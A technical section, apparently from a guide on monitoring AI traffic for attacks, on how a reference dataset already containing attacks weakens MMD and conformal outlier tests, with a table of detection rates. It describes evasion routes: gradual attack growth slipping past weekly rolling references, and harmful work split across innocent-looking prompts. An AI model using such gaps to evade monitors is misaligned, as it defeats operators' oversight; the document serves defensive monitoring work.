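### When the reference already contains attacks

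If the reference and the live batch contain the same share of the same kind of attack, the null hypothesis is true and no valid test will detect the attacks reliably. If the share is δ in the reference and ε in the live batch, the squared MMD is proportional to (ε − δ)² instead of ε². With 2% attacks in live traffic and 1% in the reference, the squared MMD is a quarter of what a clean reference would give, so the test needs about four times as much data.

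*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) measures how outliers in the reference data affect tests of single points. The standard conformal test became more conservative as the share of outliers rose, while an ideal test with a clean reference kept a false-alarm rate of 3.0%.

| Outliers in the reference | False alarms, standard test | Detection, standard test | Detection, clean reference |
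|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 37% | 39% |
| 3% | 2.0% | 32% | 39% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 29% | 41% |

Deleting the most unusual reference points to remove contamination makes the test invalid, because some of those points are benign and the threshold is too low without them. At 5% contamination, this raised the false-alarm rate to 5.4%. A safer method is to have people check the most suspicious points and delete only the confirmed outliers. At the same contamination, this kept the false-alarm rate at 2.2% and recovered about half of the lost detection rate. The method depends on people recognising attacks, which is hardest when an attack spreads harmful work over many innocent-looking prompts.

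An engineer can also avoid contamination by recording the reference under controlled conditions, such as with prompts written by staff. However, these prompts differ from real traffic, so the test will raise an alarm on almost every batch. Recent live traffic is a much closer match but is more likely to contain attacks.

Updating the reference regularly makes this trade-off worse for slow attacks. Suppose the engineer compares each week's traffic with the previous week's, and the share of attacks grows by 0.1 percentage points a week. After 50 weeks, attacks make up 5% of traffic, but each comparison covers an increase of only 0.1 points. Keeping an old reference alongside the recent one would reveal the growth, but it would also pick up a year of benign change.
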